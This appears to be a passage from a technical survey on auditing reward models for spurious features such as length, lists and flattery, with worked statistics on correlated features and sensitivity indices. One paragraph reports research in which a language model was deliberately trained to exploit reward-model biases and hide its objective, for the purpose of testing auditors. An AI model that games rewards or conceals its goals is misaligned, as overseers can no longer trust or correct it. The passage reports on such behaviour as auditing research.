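In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for features in preference data before anyone trains a reward model on it. They convert each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder then represents each difference using 32 units, about four of which are active for each pair. A language model reads five pairs that strongly activate a unit and describes the unit. The researchers keep a description only if it significantly predicts the unit's activation on other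 pairs after a Bonferroni correction.

They fit a logistic regression of the human choice on each feature, controlling for the difference in word count, to find which features people favour. In data from LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, Markdown formatting raised a response's win rate by 19 percentage points, while a refusal lowered it by 31. In hh-rlhf, people preferred responses that refused violent or illegal requests over those that engaged with them. Reddit users favoured informal language and jokes, which annotators in hh-rlhf and another dataset disliked. A reward model trained on a mixture of these datasets would receive conflicting signals.

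Across seven datasets, the units captured 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting human choices. In one dataset, where annotators had explained their choices in writing, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active units, while 33% matched at least one of four randomly chosen inactive units.

These are facts about the people who labelled the data. A reward model may learn only some of their preferences, and it may learn other preferences from its base model. To audit an existing reward model, one could replace the human choice in the regression with the difference between the two reward scores. The results would measure reliance in the associational sense, without needing a list of features in advance. The method would miss any feature that never differs between the two responses in a pair.

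### Scoring every one-word answer

For very short answers, an auditor can skip the proposals and test every possible answer. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer. That takes about 128,000 scores for a model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Gemma.

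Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different rankings. The Gemma-based one put "LOVE" first and violent words and slurs last. The Llama-based one put "freedom" first and gave many of its lowest scores to fragments of code. It also scored "homosexuals" at −11.31, below "jihadists" at −11.06. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear mostly in rejected responses in the training data, so the reward model learns to penalise the words themselves. They also found that reward models tend to overvalue common tokens.

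Some of the differences between rankings came from the language model each reward model was built on, even after accounting for benchmark rank. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) follows this up using the same exhaustive search and reward models trained for controlled comparisons.

This method can't overlook any single-token answer, but covering longer answers the same way quickly becomes impractical. Two-token answers alone would take more than 16 billion scores for a Llama-based model, so Christian and colleagues searched for longer sequences with an optimisation method, which can miss some. A low score for a single word also doesn't show how the word affects the score of a full paragraph. The results are most useful for choosing candidates for counterfactual tests on ordinary responses.

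### Measuring what a search misses

A search that reports ten features doesn't show how many it missed. Calculating its recall, the share of the reward model's features that it finds, would require a complete list of the features the model relies on, and nobody has one.

Comparing two independent searches gives a rough estimate of how many features there are in total. If one search finds ten features, the other finds eight, and four appear in both, then the second search found 40% of the first one's features. If its eight features are also 40% of the total, there are about 20. This assumes that a feature missed by one search is no more likely to be missed by the other. Searches that use similar language models to propose candidates tend to miss the same features, which makes the estimate too low.

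A tester can avoid the problem by planting a known bias in the reward model and checking whether the search reports it. Wang and colleagues did this with three features that a program can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headings, and lists. When a response had the feature, they added a bonus to its reward. In place of the judge, they used the same reward model with an equal penalty for the feature, and they added random noise to both scores. They tested only the first step of the search, in which the language model proposes candidates.

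The language model was most likely to propose the planted feature when a good share of the sampled responses had it and a good share did not. It rarely proposed the feature when almost none of them had it. Later rounds might still reach rare features through mutation, as happened with triple spaces, but this experiment didn't test that. Each point also rests on only ten trials, so five successes would give a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 76% for the success rate.

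The language model also proposed the affirmative opening when the bonus was very small compared with the noise. Wang and colleagues infer that it sometimes proposes features that don't distinguish high scores from low ones. It may have suggested the opening because chatbots often begin that way. A test should include reward models without the planted bias and count how often the search still proposes the feature, to separate detection from guessing.

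In 2022, Julius Adebayo and colleagues trained image classifiers to rely on artificial signals, such as a small tag or a blurred background, then tested whether explanation methods could reveal them. The methods highlighted influential parts of an image, measured the influence of named concepts or retrieved influential training examples. They were generally ineffective when the user didn't already know what the signal was, especially if it was hard to see, like the blur. Some of the highlighting methods also pointed to signals that the classifier didn't use.

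A 2025 test had a better outcome, though it examined a language model instead of a reward model. Researchers trained the language model to exploit known biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated it without knowing about this training, and three discovered the hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a similar model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that others can test their auditing methods.

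A planted bias is simpler than many natural ones. Wang and colleagues' bonus was the same for every prompt, while the effect of triple spaces changed sign from one topic to another. A more realistic test would plant the bias through training. As described earlier, about a hundred extra preference pairs were enough to give a reward model a strong preference for lists. The reward model might learn the preference only for certain prompts, or together with related features. The tester would know what the extra pairs contained but would have to measure what the model had learned from them.

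Even then, people can plant only the biases they think of. A method's recall on headings and lists is weak evidence of its recall on features as strange as triple spaces.

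## What correlated text features do to each method's answer

Long answers usually contain more lists, more hedging and more content than short ones. When features are correlated like this, methods can give very different answers about the same reward model, even with unlimited data. An example with a known right answer shows how far apart the answers can be.

Suppose a reward model's score is simply the length of the response. Write L for length and B for the number of list items, both standardised to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that r = L. The two features are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, which means that

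$$B = 0.9\,L + \sqrt{0.19}\;e,$$

where $e$ is a standard normal variable independent of L. Lists have no effect of their own. If someone added list items without changing the length, the score would stay the same.

### Correlation and regression

The reward in this example equals length, so list count's correlation of 0.9 with length is also its correlation with the reward. If mild optimisation raises the average length by one standard deviation, the average list count will rise by 0.9 standard deviations. But a developer who took the correlation as evidence of a preference for lists would try to remove a preference that doesn't exist.

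A regression on both features gets the effects right. With the formula for linear reliance from the earlier section on regressions,

$$\begin{pmatrix} g_L\\ g_B\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.9\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.9\\-0.9&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.9\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The correlation makes the regression's estimates less precise. The regression can estimate the separate effect of lists only from the part of B that length doesn't predict, which has a variance of 0.19. The variance of each estimated coefficient is therefore 1/0.19 ≈ 5.3 times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated. If the reward also varies for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 1, then each coefficient estimated from 100 responses has a standard error of 0.23 instead of 0.10. Reducing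 it to 0.10 would take about 530 responses.

More data won't help if the auditor measures length imperfectly. Suppose the reward model responds to the number of tokens, and the auditor's word count equals that number plus independent noise with a variance of 0.1. The word count still correlates at 0.95 with the true length. But the regression now gives a coefficient of 0.66 for the word count and 0.31 for lists, because the list count helps predict the part of the true length that the word count misses.

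### Why the variance no longer splits

The variance decomposition in the section on sensitivity analysis, also known as the Hoeffding decomposition, relies on the pieces of the reward being uncorrelated. With correlated features, the same formulas give

$$f_L = \mathbb{E}[r\mid L] = L,\qquad f_B = \mathbb{E}[r\mid B] = 0.9\,B,\qquad f_{LB} = r - f_L - f_B = -0.9\,B.$$

The formulas produce an interaction between length and lists, although the reward has no interactions and doesn't depend on lists. The variances of the three pieces are 1, 0.81 and 0.81, which add up to 2.62, while the variance of the reward is 1. Covariances between the pieces account for the difference of −1.62, so the pieces' variances are no longer shares of the reward's variance.

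Defining the piece for length as L and the piece for lists as zero works here because only one feature matters, but it doesn't solve the general problem. If the reward were L + B, its variance would be 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8, and the 1.8 that comes from the correlation would belong to neither feature alone. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) explain in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* that the decomposition is not unique when inputs are dependent, so one can't read a Sobol index as a percentage of variance explained. In *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, Iooss and Prieur (2017) review several attempts to generalise the decomposition, one of which can give a feature a negative share.

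An auditor can still compute the first-order and total indices from their definitions, using the distribution of natural text:

$$S_L = \mathrm{Var}(L) = 1,\qquad S_B = \mathrm{Var}(0.9\,B) = 0.81,$$
$$T_L = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L\mid B)] = 0.19,\qquad T_B = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L\mid L)] = 0.$$

When features are independent, a feature's total index is never smaller than its first-order index. Here the features are correlated, and length has a first-order index of 1 but a total index of only 0.19.

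The first-order index measures how well a feature predicts the reward by itself, including the influence of everything correlated with it. It doesn't depend on which other features the auditor has listed. The total index measures only what a feature adds to the other listed features, and length adds little because the list count already predicts it fairly well.

An auditor who discards features with low total indices can discard what the reward model relies on. If the list included both word count and token count, with a correlation of 0.99, neither would have a total index above 0.02. An auditor who dropped every feature below 0.05 would drop both and lose the only thing the reward model responds to.

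### Shapley effects

Shapley effects restore a set of shares that are never negative and always add up to one. The idea comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides the earnings of a team among its members. Here the features are the members, and the value of a group of features $u$ is the share of variance that the group predicts, $c(u) = \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[r\mid x_u])/\mathrm{Var}(r)$. The auditor adds the features one at a time, records how much each raises the value of the group, and averages over all $d!$ possible orders of the $d$ features:

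$$Sh_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\left[c(\text{before}_i(\pi)\cup\{i\}) - c(\text{before}_i(\pi))\right],$$

where $\text{before}_i(\pi)$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$.

If length comes first, it predicts the whole reward, so length gets 1 and lists get 0. If lists come first, they get 0.81 and length adds the remaining 0.19. Averaging over these two orders gives (1 + 0.19)/2 = 0.595 for length and (0 + 0.81)/2 = 0.405 for lists. For this model, Iooss and Prieur derive general shares of $1-\rho^2/2$ for the feature that affects the reward and $\rho^2/2$ for the other, where ρ is their correlation. As ρ approaches 1, both shares approach a half.

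A feature that the reward model ignores can therefore receive a large share. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues use the same example in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) and note that others have named the problem "Shapley's joke". An ignored feature can also rank above one that affects the reward. Suppose the reward is L + 0.5E, where E is the standardised number of exclamation marks and is independent of the other two features. The Shapley effects are 0.476 for length, 0.324 for lists and 0.2 for exclamation marks, even though lists have no effect on the reward.

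The shares also depend on how finely the auditor divides the features. Suppose r = L again, but the auditor counts both list items and bullet characters, which are nearly identical. Length now comes before both list measures in only a third of the orders, so its share falls to 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.19 = 0.46. The two list measures get 0.27 each, or 0.54 together, so measuring an irrelevant feature twice makes it look more important than length, the only relevant one.

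Shapley effects also can't distinguish correlation from interaction. If the reward is the product of two independent features, each equally likely to be −1 or +1, each feature is assigned half of the reward's variance. If two features are almost perfectly correlated and the reward uses only one of them, each is also assigned about half.

A Shapley effect close to zero supports ruling a feature out. Iooss and Prieur point out that such a value means the feature contributes little through its own effect, its interactions or its correlations. A large value doesn't establish that the reward model relies on the feature, because it may come from correlations alone.

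Shapley scores also depend on which Shapley method a report uses. A common approach divides each prediction among the features, then averages each feature's squared shares. Here, this would give 0.39 for length and 0.20 for lists if it samples features conditionally, and 1 and 0 if it samples them independently, according to a formula in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025).

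Shapley effects take a lot of computation when there are many features, because the formula uses the value of every possible group of features. An auditor can reduce the computation by averaging over a random sample of feature orderings and evaluating a surrogate in place of the reward model, but the surrogate has to be accurate. In a test with three inputs, Iooss and Prieur got satisfactory estimates from a surrogate with a predictive score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, but precision fell quickly with less accurate surrogates. A surrogate built on surface features may score far lower than 0.98 on a real reward model.

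### Proportional marginal effects

Herin and colleagues designed proportional marginal effects to give nothing to features that the model doesn't use. Their method also averages over the orders of the features, but it gives some orders more weight than others. It starts from the total indices, and for two features it comes down to

$$PME_i = T_i + \frac{T_i}{T_1+T_2}\left(1 - T_1 - T_2\right).$$

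Each feature gets its total index plus a share of the remaining variance proportional to that index. In the example, length gets 0.19 + (0.19/0.19) × 0.81 = 1 and lists get 0. Herin and colleagues prove that unused features get zero and used features get a positive share, as long as no feature is an exact function of the others.

The two allocations also differ when both features matter. Suppose the reward is L + 0.1B, with a small bonus for lists. The Shapley effect of lists is then 0.42, only slightly above the 0.405 they get when the reward does not depend on them. Their proportional marginal effect is 0.01. For two jointly normal features with equal variances and a linear reward, the proportional shares are proportional to the squares of the coefficients, here 1 and 0.01.

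Noisy scores can break the guarantee of a zero share. If random differences in wording add 0.02 to the variance of the reward, the total for length rises from 0.19 to 0.21 and the total for lists rises from 0 to 0.02. Lists then get a share of 0.02/0.23, or about 9%. An auditor should subtract the noise first or compute the shares from a fitted surrogate.

### Four indices per feature

*Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* doesn't reduce each feature's influence to a single share. A lender's model may never see an applicant's ethnicity but still depend on it through the applicant's postcode, so people who study fairness need to know about both direct influence and influence through correlated features.

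The method replaces the correlated features with independent variables, which it constructs one at a time. If lists come first, the variables are B and the part of length that B doesn't predict. The reward is then 0.9B plus that remainder, and lists account for 0.81 of its variance. If lists come last, the variables are L and the part of B that length doesn't predict. The reward depends only on L, so lists account for nothing. With independent variables, the ordinary first-order and total indices work again, and each feature gets both indices from each position:

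| | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Length, including influence it shares with lists | 1 | 1 |
| Length, excluding it | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Lists, including influence they share with length | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Lists, excluding it | 0 | 0 |

For each feature, correlation causes any difference between the two rows, and interactions cause any difference between the two columns. Lists are associated with the output only through another feature, a pattern the paper calls a "bouncing effect". Unlike Shapley effects, the four indices separate correlations from interactions, but they don't add up to one.

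Length has an index of only 0.19 when shared influence is excluded, even though it completely determines the reward. None of the four indices measures how the reward changes when only length changes.

### Sampling the features independently

The auditor can break the correlation by drawing each feature independently. Replacing a response's length with an independent draw changes the reward by the difference between the two lengths, and half the average square of that difference is 1. Replacing the list count does not change the reward. The total indices are therefore 1 for length and 0 for list count, as are the elementary effects.

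Drawing features independently is a problem because it produces many combinations that hardly ever occur in natural responses. About 2.5% of these draws are at least one standard deviation below average in length and at least one above average in lists, but fewer than 1 in 200,000 natural responses are. Roughly 35% of the draws fall outside the region that contains 99% of natural responses.

This matters most when the auditor evaluates a surrogate. Suppose the surrogate predicts a score of 0.5L + 0.5B. On natural text, its errors have a variance of only 0.05, so it explains 95% of the variance of the reward, even though it gives lists the same effect as length. On independently sampled features, its errors would have a variance of 0.5, but the auditor has no real scores for those combinations and so can't measure these errors.

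*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) makes this objection to a popular machine learning method that shuffles one feature's values across the dataset and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Shuffling produces the same combinations as independent sampling. The paper gives the example of a medical model that has to make predictions for pregnant men. The model has to extrapolate to such cases, and its predictions there depend more on the type of model than on the data.

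In one simulation, the outcome depends on one feature plus a little noise. A second feature has no effect but has a correlation of 0.9 with the first. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, learns the relationship well where there is data. Elsewhere, some trees base their predictions on the relevant feature and others on the irrelevant one, so shuffling the irrelevant feature changes the forest's predictions. In a larger simulation with ten features, forests and neural networks ranked two correlated features above three others with the same true coefficient, and often above one whose coefficient was 20% larger. Linear regression ranked them correctly because the true relationship was linear, so it extrapolated correctly.

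Hooker and Mentch recommend drawing the feature from its distribution given the others, or refitting the model without the feature. Both methods avoid extrapolation by using the conditional total index again, and both lower the importance of correlated features. For a linear model, Hooker and Mentch show that the resulting measures are proportional to the squared coefficient times the feature's variance that the other features don't predict. In the example, that variance is 0.19 for length.

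### Restricted permutation and accumulated local effects

Later work has tried to avoid the unrealistic combinations in two ways. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) restrict the shuffling in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. They transform each feature so that it is normally distributed, then predict it from the other features. They shuffle only the prediction errors, add them back to the predictions and convert the result to the original scale. In the example, each response keeps the 0.9L part of its list count and gets the remainder from another response, so the new list counts have the same correlation with length as the old ones. The method preserves the features' joint distribution exactly if the transformed features are jointly normal.

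Borgonovo and colleagues also prove that, if the model predicts perfectly, free shuffling increases the average squared error by twice the total index under independent sampling, and restricted shuffling increases it by twice the conditional total index. (Both indices are in units of variance.) For length, these increases are 2 and 0.38. In Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature simulation, raising the correlation between the first two features from 0 to 0.9 lowers their true conditional importance from 0.167 to 0.033, below the 0.044 of an uncorrelated feature with half the coefficient. Restricted shuffling avoids impossible text, but it measures how much a feature adds to the others instead of how strongly the reward responds to it.

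The choice of restriction on shuffling can greatly change a feature's measured importance. In a regression on house prices with interactions between features, free shuffling gave one feature an importance of about 220. The method described above reduced this to 0.72, while a variant that generates artificial copies of the features reduced it only to 54.

Zhu and Apley argue that underestimating a correlated feature is as bad as extrapolating. Their measures build on accumulated local effects. To apply the basic version to length, the auditor divides the range of lengths into short intervals. For each response in an interval, the surrogate predicts the score at the interval's two ends, with the other features unchanged. The auditor averages the differences within each interval, adds up the averages from the shortest lengths to the longest, and takes the variance of the resulting curve. Because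 the intervals are short, every prediction is close to a real response. In the example, each difference equals the width of the interval, so the curve is L and its variance is 1. For lists, every difference is 0.

This gives up the requirement that the results add up to the variance of the reward, and Zhu and Apley defend that choice. In an example adapted from theirs, the reward is L − B, a bonus for length and an equal penalty for lists. The two terms nearly cancel in natural text, so the reward's variance is only 0.2. If the results had to add up to 0.2, each feature would get 0.1, and both would seem unimportant. Yet changing either feature alone by a standard deviation would change the score by one point. Accumulated local effects give each feature a variance of 1. An auditor who expects optimisation to produce long answers without lists needs to know about both effects.

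For rewards with interactions, Zhu and Apley accumulate the changes along separate paths instead of averaging them first. They report that their rankings resemble those from shuffling and Shapley values when correlations are mild, and are more reliable than those rankings when correlations are strong. Borgonovo and colleagues had mixed results with their own two indices based on accumulated local effects. One ranked the features in the ten-feature simulation incorrectly. The other gave the correlated features the same importance as uncorrelated ones with equal coefficients, which is wrong if the goal is the conditional total index but is what Zhu and Apley want from a measure of effect.

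Neither approach can correct a surrogate that has learned the wrong effects. For the surrogate 0.5L + 0.5B, accumulated local effects give both features a variance of 0.25, and restricted shuffling also treats them equally. Zhu and Apley take the fitted model as given and aim only to describe it accurately. Someone auditing a reward model uses the surrogate only as a tool for studying that model, and needs text in which lists and length vary separately to correct the surrogate.

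### Rewritten text, probes and searches

A rewriter can produce a short answer with many lists, even though such text may be unusual. The reward model then scores that text directly, so no surrogate model has to extrapolate. If the score is strange, it reflects the reward model's own behaviour, which optimisation may be able to exploit.

The rewriter may not change lists alone, however. Suppose that raising the list count by one standard deviation also lengthens the response by half a standard deviation. The score rises by

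$$r(L+0.5) - r(L) = 0.5,$$

and the auditor attributes a 0.5-point effect to lists that have none. This is better than comparing natural responses, where one more standard deviation of lists comes with 0.9 of length, but it is still wrong. The double rewrite used by Reber and colleagues doesn't help if removing the lists also removes the added length.

The auditor can correct the estimate if the amount of added length varies. Suppose two rewrites each add one standard deviation of lists, but one adds 0.8 standard deviations of length and the other adds 0.2. The scores rise by 0.8 and 0.2, respectively. A line through the two points predicts no score change when no length is added, so the list effect is zero. If every rewrite added 0.5 standard deviations of length, no analysis of the scores could separate the two features. The auditor would need rewrites that add lists without changing the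 word count, or rewrites that add length without lists.

The correlation can also affect probes. Suppose the reward model's hidden state contains L and B as two separate numbers, and the reward head uses only the first. If the auditor builds a list probe by comparing natural responses with many lists to those with few, the average difference is proportional to (0.9, 1). Removing this direction changes the score from L to (L − 0.9B)/1.81 and reduces its variance by 94%, to 0.06. The auditor might then conclude that the reward model relied almost entirely on lists. A probe built from pairs that differ only in lists would be (0, 1), and removing it would leave every score unchanged.

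In an automated search, the correlation mostly affects which features the language model proposes. If it compares two random responses, the higher-scoring one has more lists about 86% of the time, so lists are an obvious candidate. A clean counterfactual test would then reject lists, but a test with the rewriter above would accept them with an effect of 0.5. Testing on new prompts would repeat the error, because the same rewriter would add length there too.

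### Choosing an index

The right measure depends on what the auditor wants to know. The table gives the results for the example.

| Question | Measure | Length | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will mild optimisation increase the feature? | Correlation with reward | 1 | 0.9 |
| How well does the feature predict the reward by itself? | First-order index on natural text | 1 | 0.81 |
| How much does it add to the other features? | Total index on natural text | 0.19 | 0 |
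| Does the score respond when only this feature changes? | Regression coefficient, elementary effect, clean rewrite or accumulated local effects | 1 | 0 |
| How much variance does each feature account for if correlated features split what they share? | Shapley effect | 0.595 | 0.405 |
| How much does each account for if unused features get nothing? | Proportional marginal effect | 1 | 0 |

To decide which preference to remove from a reward model, a developer needs to know whether changing a feature changes the score. A developer choosing which features to monitor during training instead needs to know how strongly each feature correlates with the score. Shapley effects are useful for summarizing where the variance in the score comes from, but a positive share is not evidence that the feature affects the score.

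### When to group features

Sometimes the auditor doesn't need to separate the correlated features. In the example with exclamation marks, if the auditor treats length and lists as one group, the group accounts for 0.8 of the variance and exclamation marks for 0.2. The first-order index, total index, Shapley effect and proportional marginal effect all give these figures, because the group is independent of exclamation marks and doesn't interact with them. Grouping also solves the duplicated list count problem, since a group's share doesn't depend on how many times the auditor measures its members.

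A regression can estimate the combined effect of correlated features precisely even when it can't separate their individual effects. With 100 responses, the coefficients of length and lists each had a standard error of 0.23, but their sum had a standard error of only 0.10. The sum is the change in reward when both features rise by one standard deviation. Its error is smaller because an overestimate of one coefficient usually comes with an underestimate of the other, so the errors largely cancel.

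The separate indices of correlated features don't determine their importance as a group. Whether the reward is L + B or L − B, each feature accounts for a variance of 0.19 once the other is known. But the two together account for 3.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend removing or shuffling pairs of correlated features together and then refitting the model.

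Grouping correlated features makes sense when they measure the same thing, as word count and token count do, or when the developer would respond to all of them the same way. It also makes sense when the auditor has only natural text and too little of it to tell the features apart. The groups should be nearly independent, because correlated groups would cause the same problems as correlated features.

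Iooss and Prieur object that an analyst may still need the separate indices. An auditor needs them whenever one feature in the group bears on quality and another doesn't. For example, length and the number of correct facts are strongly correlated in many collections of answers. The reward model is meant to reward correct facts, but rewarding length may be a fault, and an index for the group would combine the two. The auditor then has to separate them with rewrites that change one feature and not the other.

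## Deciding whether a rewarded feature is spurious

Experiments on a reward model can show that a feature affects the reward, but not whether the feature bears on quality, so an auditor also needs a standard for whether it should affect the reward. Longer answers, for example, may deserve their higher scores because they say more. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier corrections for length bias made reward models less accurate because the corrections ignored the legitimate influence of length.

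### A definition relative to the true reward

Lamparth and colleagues define "spurious" in terms of a true reward $R$, the quality that developers want the reward model to measure. Write $\phi_i$ for the feature in question and $\phi_{-i}$ for all the other features on the auditor's list. The feature is spurious if, on the audit distribution,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R \mid x, \phi_{-i}, \phi_i\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid x, \phi_{-i}\right].$$

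The equation means that someone who knows the prompt $x$ and the other features learns nothing more about the response's average quality by also knowing this feature. If the two sides of the equation differ, the feature is structurally relevant.

Whether a feature counts as spurious depends on which other features are listed, just as a regression coefficient depends on which other variables are included. Suppose quality is the number of correct facts, and each answer uses 25 words per fact plus a varying amount of padding. Length is relevant if it is the only feature listed, but spurious once the number of correct facts is listed too.

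The definition fails if the writer never pads. Length and the number of facts then determine each other, so the number of facts adds no information once the length is known, and even correct facts would count as spurious. Lamparth and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no listed feature duplicates the others and that responses can differ in one feature while matching on the rest.

The definition also classes a feature only as relevant or not, without measuring how relevant it is. If thoroughness makes longer answers slightly better, length counts as relevant, even when a reward model rewards it ten times as much as it should. Lamparth and colleagues accept that their definition will tend to class features like length as relevant and so miss some faults.

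### Why preference data can't settle it

Many different rewards can explain the human choices used to train a reward model, so those choices alone may not identify the true reward. If every answer in the data uses 25 words per correct fact and has no padding, a reward of 1 point per correct fact and a reward of 0.04 points per word predict the same probability of each human choice. More pairs of the same kind won't distinguish the two rewards.

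Padded answers would separate a reward for length from a reward for thoroughness, but the labels would still record only which response annotators chose, without their reasons. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) examined 14 preference datasets and found that the chosen responses were generally longer than the rejected ones. The annotators may have valued thoroughness, or they may have skimmed both responses and picked the one that looked like more work, and the labels would be the same in either case.

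Annotators also use different standards. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study that tested whether people prefer neutral responses to informative ones. Where this rule applied, it matched 58.0% of choices in one dataset and 40.8% in another. In a second study they cite, three psychiatrists rated the same responses using a shared rubric and barely agreed, with an intraclass correlation of 0.09 to 0.30 (1 is perfect agreement). Interviews showed that the differences came from incompatible clinical frameworks.

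### Asking people about the same pairs

An auditor can show people the same counterfactual pairs that the reward model scored. If people favor the added feature as much as the reward model does, the reward may be justified. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with their double rewrites, using 100 pairs for each of the five features.

| Feature | Exaggerated version | Questions | Agreement among raters |
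|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Longer, with nothing else changed | From Chatbot Arena users | 71.9% |
| Structure | Organised as a list | From Chatbot Arena users | 80.7% |
| Jargon | Uses technical terms | From Chatbot Arena users | 77.3% |
| Flattery | Validates the user's view | Generated, each stating an opinion | 74.1% |
| Vagueness | Mentions many aspects without detail | About language-processing research | 85.7% |

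Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Online participants judged the first four features. The researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions required expertise, so those raters knew what the study was testing.

The study's two main measures are skew, the share of pairs in which a model prefers the exaggerated version, and miscalibration, the share in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's. Overall, skew was above 60% and miscalibration was close to 40%.

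Skew is hard to interpret without knowing how often people prefer the same feature. The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs and people did in 33.7%, which suggests a fault. The reward models were nearly indifferent to jargon, choosing it 47.5% of the time, but people chose it only 20.9% of the time, so the models fail to penalise something that people dislike.

Miscalibration has to be compared with the disagreement expected by chance. If reward models and people chose jargon independently at those two rates, they would disagree on 49% of pairs. The observed figure is just over 50%, so the reward models' choices were almost no help in predicting people's. For lists, independent choices would produce disagreement on about 19% of pairs. The observed 15% is low mainly because both the models and people nearly always picked the list.

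Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly each feature correlated with preferences on these pairs. The correlation averaged −0.12 with the human choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices, so on average people slightly disfavoured the features while the model favoured them. This difference in sign matters more than the difference in size, which is all that the researchers compare when they describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences. The human average also hides variation between features, since people clearly favoured lists.

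The human labels are noisy. The agreement rate counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so three people choosing at random would score 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 75%. Agreement on length and flattery was no higher than this. The votes can still show that people tend to prefer shorter versions, but they don't reliably identify the better version in a given pair. The miscalibration formula adds to the problem by treating a tie as a vote against the exaggerated version, and 11 of the 100 length pairs had a tie or a full split.

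Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models after adding training pairs in which the rejected response had an exaggerated feature. The models' preference for longer versions fell by 15.2 percentage points, toward the human rate. Their disagreement with people on individual pairs fell by only 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 17.8 points to a rise of 11.0.

The case of flattery shows a deeper problem with using people's choices as the standard. People chose the flattering version about half the time, slightly more often than the reward models did. By this standard, the reward models didn't reward flattery enough, so Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the further drop after retraining as an overcorrection. A developer who thinks flattery is bad for users, even when they enjoy it, needs a different standard.

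### Asking an LLM judge

An LLM judge can compare thousands of pairs cheaply, but its preferences differ from people's. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, model the difference as

$$Z^{\text{judge}} = \beta\, Z^{\text{human}} + \gamma^{\top} X,$$

where $Z^{\text{human}}$ is a hidden score behind people's ratings, $Z^{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's equivalent, and $X$ lists features such as length and formatting. If an entry of γ is positive, the judge favours that feature more than people do.

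The method converts the judge's probability for each possible rating into a score, $Z^{\text{judge}}$. It then predicts the human ratings from this score and the features using an ordered logistic regression, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to ratings with several levels.

The study tested six judges on two datasets. BigGen Bench has 2,780 responses that people rated on a five-point scale, and the Chatbot Arena sample has 5,000 questions with two responses each. The study started with 47 features and combined the strongly correlated ones.

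All six judges gave longer responses lower scores than people did, relative to the other features. The length coefficients ranged from −0.39 to −0.83 on BigGen Bench and from −0.54 to −2.05 on Chatbot Arena. On Chatbot Arena, the judges also undervalued creative, engaging writing and overvalued bold text. For GPT-4.1, the length coefficient there was −0.54. If people like two responses equally, making one of them a standard deviation longer relative to the other multiplies the odds that GPT-4.1 prefers it by $e^{-0.54}$, or about 0.58. (The coefficients aren't directly comparable between judges, because a more decisive judge has a wider range of scores.)

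This seems to contradict Bharadwaj and colleagues, who found that LLM judges favoured exaggerated features more than people did, with one of the largest gaps for length. The results may differ because their rewriter added words without being asked to add substance, while longer natural responses often contain more substance, which people may value more than judges do. The regression can't confirm this, since it describes associations in existing text. Maia Polo and colleagues also point out that a gap may reflect a human bias instead of a judge's.

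Using an LLM judge as the standard would therefore make a reward for natural length seem more excessive than people consider it. The error goes the other way for flattery, which the LLM judges favored far more than people did. A search for spurious features that rules out those the judge favors would rule out flattery.

A few human ratings can improve the judge. Maia Polo and colleagues fitted a simpler version of their model, without features, to between 20 and 320 human ratings. The corrected judges predicted new human ratings more accurately than the uncorrected judges did, and their probabilities were better calibrated. This correction makes the judge agree more with people, including where people are biased.

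### Holding correctness fixed

When a question has a known answer, whether a response is correct doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Fein and colleagues relied on this in their school mathematics test, where they treated any effect of length among correct answers as a fault.

But correctness is only part of quality. A hedged wrong answer is better than a confident wrong answer, and a clear explanation is better than a confusing one that reaches the same answer. Some tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, have no correct answer.

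The result can also depend on how one tests correctness. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty on length, its accuracy didn't change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but fell from 0.56 to 0.41 on TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer. An auditor who checked only multiple-choice questions would have concluded that the penalty removed only padding.

Whether a rewarded feature counts as spurious can depend on the standard used. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested don't reward flattery too much compared with people or LLM judges. But the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested often gave higher scores to responses that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, which is a fault if the standard is correctness.

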